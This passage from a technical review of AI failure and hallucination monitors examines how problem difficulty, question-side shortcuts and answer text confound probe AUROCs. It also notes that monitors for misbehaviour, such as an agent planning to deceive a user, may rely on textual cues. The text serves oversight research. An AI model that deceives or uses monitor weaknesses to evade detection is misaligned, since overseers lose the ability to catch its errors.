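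Saghir chose the sign on separate validation data. The choice was right on all four original tasks and raised the average AUROC from 0.575 to 0.625. But reversing the toxic-chat score raised its AUROC to only 0.543, well below the 0.656 of the classifier trained on labels. An operator who has labels may therefore get better results by training a classifier on the spread features, as Srey and colleagues do, than by using the labels only to choose a sign. Such a classifier might still not transfer to other data. Saghir's classifier, trained on toxic chat and hate speech, had an AUROC of only 0.555 on Civil Comments.

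Another option is to flag any distance that is rare among normal prompts, whether large or small, which avoids having to choose a sign. Saghir tried this using only normal examples. It raised the AUROC from 0.406 to 0.494 on hate speech and from 0.468 to 0.502 on Civil Comments, which removed most of the reversal but left detection at chance. On spam, where large distances had been a good warning sign, the AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.691.

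Yeats and colleagues instead calibrate the score separately for each answer. They change the number in the answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, compute the score for all six variants, and measure how many standard deviations the original answer's score is from their average. This removes differences between subjects, and the Hidden Score's AUROC for small numerical errors rose from 0.56 to 0.96. The method needs no labels when it runs, but it assumes that a correct answer scores lower than its altered versions. It also requires six more passes through the model, and the monitor must be able to find and alter the answer, which is easy for a number in a fixed template but much harder for a paragraph of prose.

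## Could the signal be problem difficulty or an artefact of the benchmark?

A score can predict failure without containing any information about the attempt, even when its sign is right and the answers are equally long. Some questions are much harder than others for a given model, so a score that is high for hard questions and low for easy ones will rank most failures above most successes. It may still be useless for telling a bad answer from a good one to the same question.

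*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An AI agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. If each attempt is scored by its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easier task and 0.9 for the harder one, the AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Within either task, all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

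### Splitting the AUROC

The 20 attempts give 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a failure and a success. Of these, 82 pair attempts from different tasks, and the score ranks 81 of them correctly. The other 18 pair attempts from the same task, which tie, so each pair counts as half a correct ranking. The total is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

In general, let problem c have F_c failures and S_c successes, and let F and S be the totals. The share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem is

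λ = Σ F_c S_c / (F × S).

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, uses this share to split the AUROC of the pooled attempts:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between).

The within-problem part is the average of the per-problem AUROCs, weighted by F_c S_c. It is exactly 0.5 for any score that depends only on the question. The between-problem part covers the remaining pairs.

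If each of K problems is attempted the same number of times, λ is at most 1/K. On a benchmark with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a λ of about 0.07%. At that value, if a score's within-problem AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1 while its between-problem AUROC stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003. With one attempt per problem, which Bulut describes as the standard design, λ is zero and the within-problem AUROC cannot be computed.

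A score that detects failing attempts would also do well on pairs from different problems, so a useful monitor could have a high pooled AUROC. But a score that tracks only problem difficulty could have one too. Differences between questions can also hide a signal. For example, when Yeats and colleagues combined three subjects, the Hidden Score's AUROC fell well below its value for multiplication.

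The split depends only on how a score ranks the attempts, so it applies in the same way to a variance, a path length or a position along a direction.

### How well difficulty predicts failure

Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct, using 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each answer by the success rate of the other answers to the same problem. This score had an AUROC of 0.873, even though there was only one other answer for 92% of the problems. According to Bulut, published probes that predict the outcome of reasoning from hidden states score between 0.79 and 0.95.

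Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes, using 128 problems with 256 answers each from a smaller reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The probe uses hidden states from the answer's first four tokens. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the original study. Bulut also tested it within each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, and the average AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The within-problem AUROC was also indistinguishable from chance at nine later points, up to 512 tokens.

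The pooled AUROC fell quickly too, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 after 32. Bulut attributes this to information about the problem from the prompt, which is still present in the earliest hidden states but fades as the model writes.

A probe trained to rank answers across problems might miss a signal that exists only within individual problems. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training a new probe. The new probe performed at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32. Separate probes for each problem showed a clear early signal in three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had sometimes answered with almost no reasoning. Some failed attempts are recognisable from the start, but these three problems accounted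 for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

### Does hidden-state movement add to difficulty?

The rebuilt probe measures direction. In a separate experiment, Bulut tested movement in two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 mathematics problems. The measurements included the size of the step from one token's hidden state to the next, relative to the hidden state's length, and the cosine change between the two states, which is similar to what Hendricks tracked. Bulut summarised these measurements and several measures of output uncertainty as fifteen features, calculated over the first 512 tokens.

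The baseline used only information available before the model started writing: the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple counts from its text and the model's identity. On 33 held-out runs, the baseline's AUROC was 0.828. Adding the fifteen features raised it to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.167.

That interval is consistent with no gain, but also with a large one. For Gemma-4, the baseline already ranked all 16 held-out runs perfectly, so the features couldn't improve the ranking. On Ministral-3's 17 runs, they raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76. The experiment also didn't test movement separately from output uncertainty, and its results don't cover what happens after the first 512 tokens.

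Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had far more data on direction. They used two larger open models, each of which had made ten attempts at 500 programming tasks, and trained linear probes on hidden states taken after the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 on the first model and 0.513 on the second, where the test was precise enough to rule out values of about 0.554 or higher. On the second model, three measures of the run's length so far beat the best probe on pooled AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09, but they scored 0.50 within tasks, so length had mostly indicated which task the agent was attempting.

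They also tested classifiers on the agent's visible behaviour, such as error messages and repeated actions, using 80,036 runs by three Llama-3 models:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the same model on the same task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour over 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Behaviour over 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Behaviour over 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
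| Behaviour over 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Signs of a failing attempt evidently accumulate as the run goes on. They were clearer in weaker models. On another benchmark with 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. A monitor developed on small models may therefore do much worse on stronger ones.

### A signal within the same question

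The one positive result for early hidden states comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). A linear probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a response predicted whether the eventual answer would be right. The model, which has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through its layers four times, was answering synthetic logic questions. Kirin kept only responses that hadn't stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens.

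Across questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683, about the same as the 0.681 from token probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as the length of the required proof. But Kirin also compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that difficulty couldn't explain any difference between them. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%).

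However, the text also contained this information. A simple classifier using word frequencies in the question and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. The hidden-state result is also uncertain in other settings. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school arithmetic and 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals included chance.

### Difficulty and measures of spread

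Semantic entropy and EigenScore give one score per question, so their within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. They detect questions that the model answers unreliably, which is a form of difficulty.

For confabulation, a signal of problem difficulty may be just what the operator wants. If a model has never learned a fact, nearly every attempt to state it will fail, so there are few correct attempts to separate from the wrong ones.

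Path measures are different because each attempt has its own path, but they can still track difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues, for example, found a link between difficulty and length-corrected directness. In programming, the link appeared in reasoning models but not in comparable instruction-tuned models, whose median correlation was −0.04. A directness score could therefore seem to detect failing attempts in one model because it tracks difficulty there, but not in another model where it doesn't track difficulty.

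Furuya and Tanimura checked StALT on answers of similar length. Matching length doesn't control for difficulty, because answers of similar length can still be to problems that differ in difficulty.

Vilas and colleagues generated five reasoning traces per problem, so at most 0.5% of the pairs of traces in their science test and 3.3% in their mathematics test came from the same problem. Their pooled AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 are therefore little evidence that the path measures can tell good attempts at a problem from bad ones. But when they used the measures to choose among traces for the same problem, accuracy was 2.6% higher on average than with a majority vote. A score that tracked only difficulty would be the same for every trace of a problem, so it couldn't pick out the better ones. Trace length might still explain the gain.

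A researcher could test spread directly on the 5,632 answers to Bulut's 22 problems. They could compute the variance and the path length per token for each answer, then compare answers of similar length within each problem.

### Clues in the question

A classifier can predict which questions a model will get wrong without access to the model. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier on question vectors from a small text-embedding model to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

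A classifier that sees only the question could predict whether Llama-3 will answer correctly by learning which subjects the model is bad at, or that yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, such a classifier scored 0.826, and a neural network trained on Llama-3's hidden states scored 0.888. When Seo and colleagues kept any subject area from appearing in both the training and the test data, the scores fell to 0.576 and 0.703. Most of the original performance came from recognising the subject, though the hidden states did contain some further information. A measure based only on the probability of a one-word answer rose slightly, from 0.692 to 0.731, and overtook the hidden-state classifier.

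A trained spread classifier could learn the same shortcut if some subjects typically produce more scattered hidden states. A fixed formula can't learn this shortcut from labels, but it can still score better when the subjects with more scatter happen to be the ones the model gets wrong.

### Answers in the prompt

*PARALLAX* examines a more direct artefact. It compares 22 detectors on six datasets and reports that four of the datasets put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. A detector might then succeed by comparing the wording of the two answers, without measuring the model's own uncertainty.

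The clearest evidence comes from DRIFT, a logistic probe introduced in the same study. Its inputs are the differences between hidden states at four layers, the sizes of those differences, and the cosine similarities, so it can use both direction and movement. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 in the original format but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Some of the fall may be due to the switch to the model's own errors, which probes usually detect less well.

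The study's text-only control, TxtEmb, is less convincing. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, but the published formula measures the similarity between the false answer and the reference answer. That similarity is the same whichever of the two answers is being tested, so it can't distinguish them. The researchers presumably compared the answer being tested with the reference, in which case the control used the correct answer. A fairer control would be a classifier trained only on the wording of answers.

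*PARALLAX* concludes that only DRIFT and a linear version of SAPLMA reliably beat chance on its more controlled datasets. Both had an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B, and both averaged about 0.88 across twelve models. Movement between layers contributed little to DRIFT's performance, since a version that used the hidden states themselves instead of their differences averaged 0.883. HalluShift, an untrained measure of the change in direction between two layers, scored 0.31 on HaluBench and no more than 0.52 on any dataset. INSIDE, which introduced EigenScore, scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on every dataset except TruthfulQA, where it scored 0.59.

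The study's logistic probe on variance across ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.82 on HaluBench and 0.78 on RAGTruth, a set of responses based on source documents. The RAGTruth figure would be by far the best on that dataset, but according to the paper's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there. The paper also describes HaluBench as free of the text artefact, although its results table gives TxtEmb an AUROC of 0.77 on it. These contradictions make it hard to know how much weight to give the spread results.

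If the ten samples came from the prompt alone, the variance probe had no information about the answer it was evaluating. It could then have reached 0.82 only by detecting prompts that tended to come with false answers, which is the shortcut Seo and colleagues describe.

On TruthfulQA the variance probe scored 0.27, far below chance. *PARALLAX* attributes the reversal to popular myths, which models repeat confidently and with little variation. But a logistic probe learns from its training labels whether high or low variance indicates an error, so low variance among myths shouldn't reverse it. The train-test split is another possible cause. TruthfulQA supplied a true and a false answer to each question, and the paper describes balancing the split by label but doesn't mention keeping each pair together. If both answers to a question have nearly identical variances and only the true one is in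 the training data, the probe learns to associate those variances with truth and then misclassifies the false answer in the test data.

### Text that reveals the behaviour

In an earlier version of the logic experiment, Kirin stopped reading each response just before the line marked as the final answer. A later check of 1,557 responses found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by that point. A probe could succeed by detecting that statement, so the test didn't show that hidden states predict an answer before the model gives it.

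Monitors for misbehaviour have a similar weakness. *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* (Boxo et al., 2025) reports that removing textual cues to the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 10 to 30 points. A covariance computed over the same tokens could depend on the same cues. If an agent writes that it plans to deceive the user, those words can change both where the hidden states lie and how they vary. A monitor might then catch the plan from the text alone.

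### When difficulty is enough

In the two-task example, suppose a reviewer has time to check ten of the 20 attempts. The question-only score, which uses no information about the attempts, would select all ten attempts at the harder task, and the reviewer would find nine of the ten failures. The score would also be enough to decide which tasks to give to a stronger model.

A score that tracks only problem difficulty would not help pick out the one successful attempt at a harder task, and it would miss the one failure at an easier task. An operator who wants to stop a run that is going wrong, or catch a single lie in answer to an easy question, needs a score that distinguishes good from bad attempts at the same problem.

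Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the difference by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With two million tokens, one model solved 162 tasks when the system favoured tasks likely to succeed with few tokens, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. On the other model, adding a monitor that could stop a run after five turns brought no improvement at any budget.

They then simulated better monitors to find out when stopping runs early would help. A monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and 0.93 with five million, whereas the early monitors they had tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. Those thresholds apply when the goal is to save computation and stopping a run that would have succeeded is a serious loss. If a failed run could do real damage, stopping it might justify many more false alarms, and a weaker monitor could be worth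 using.
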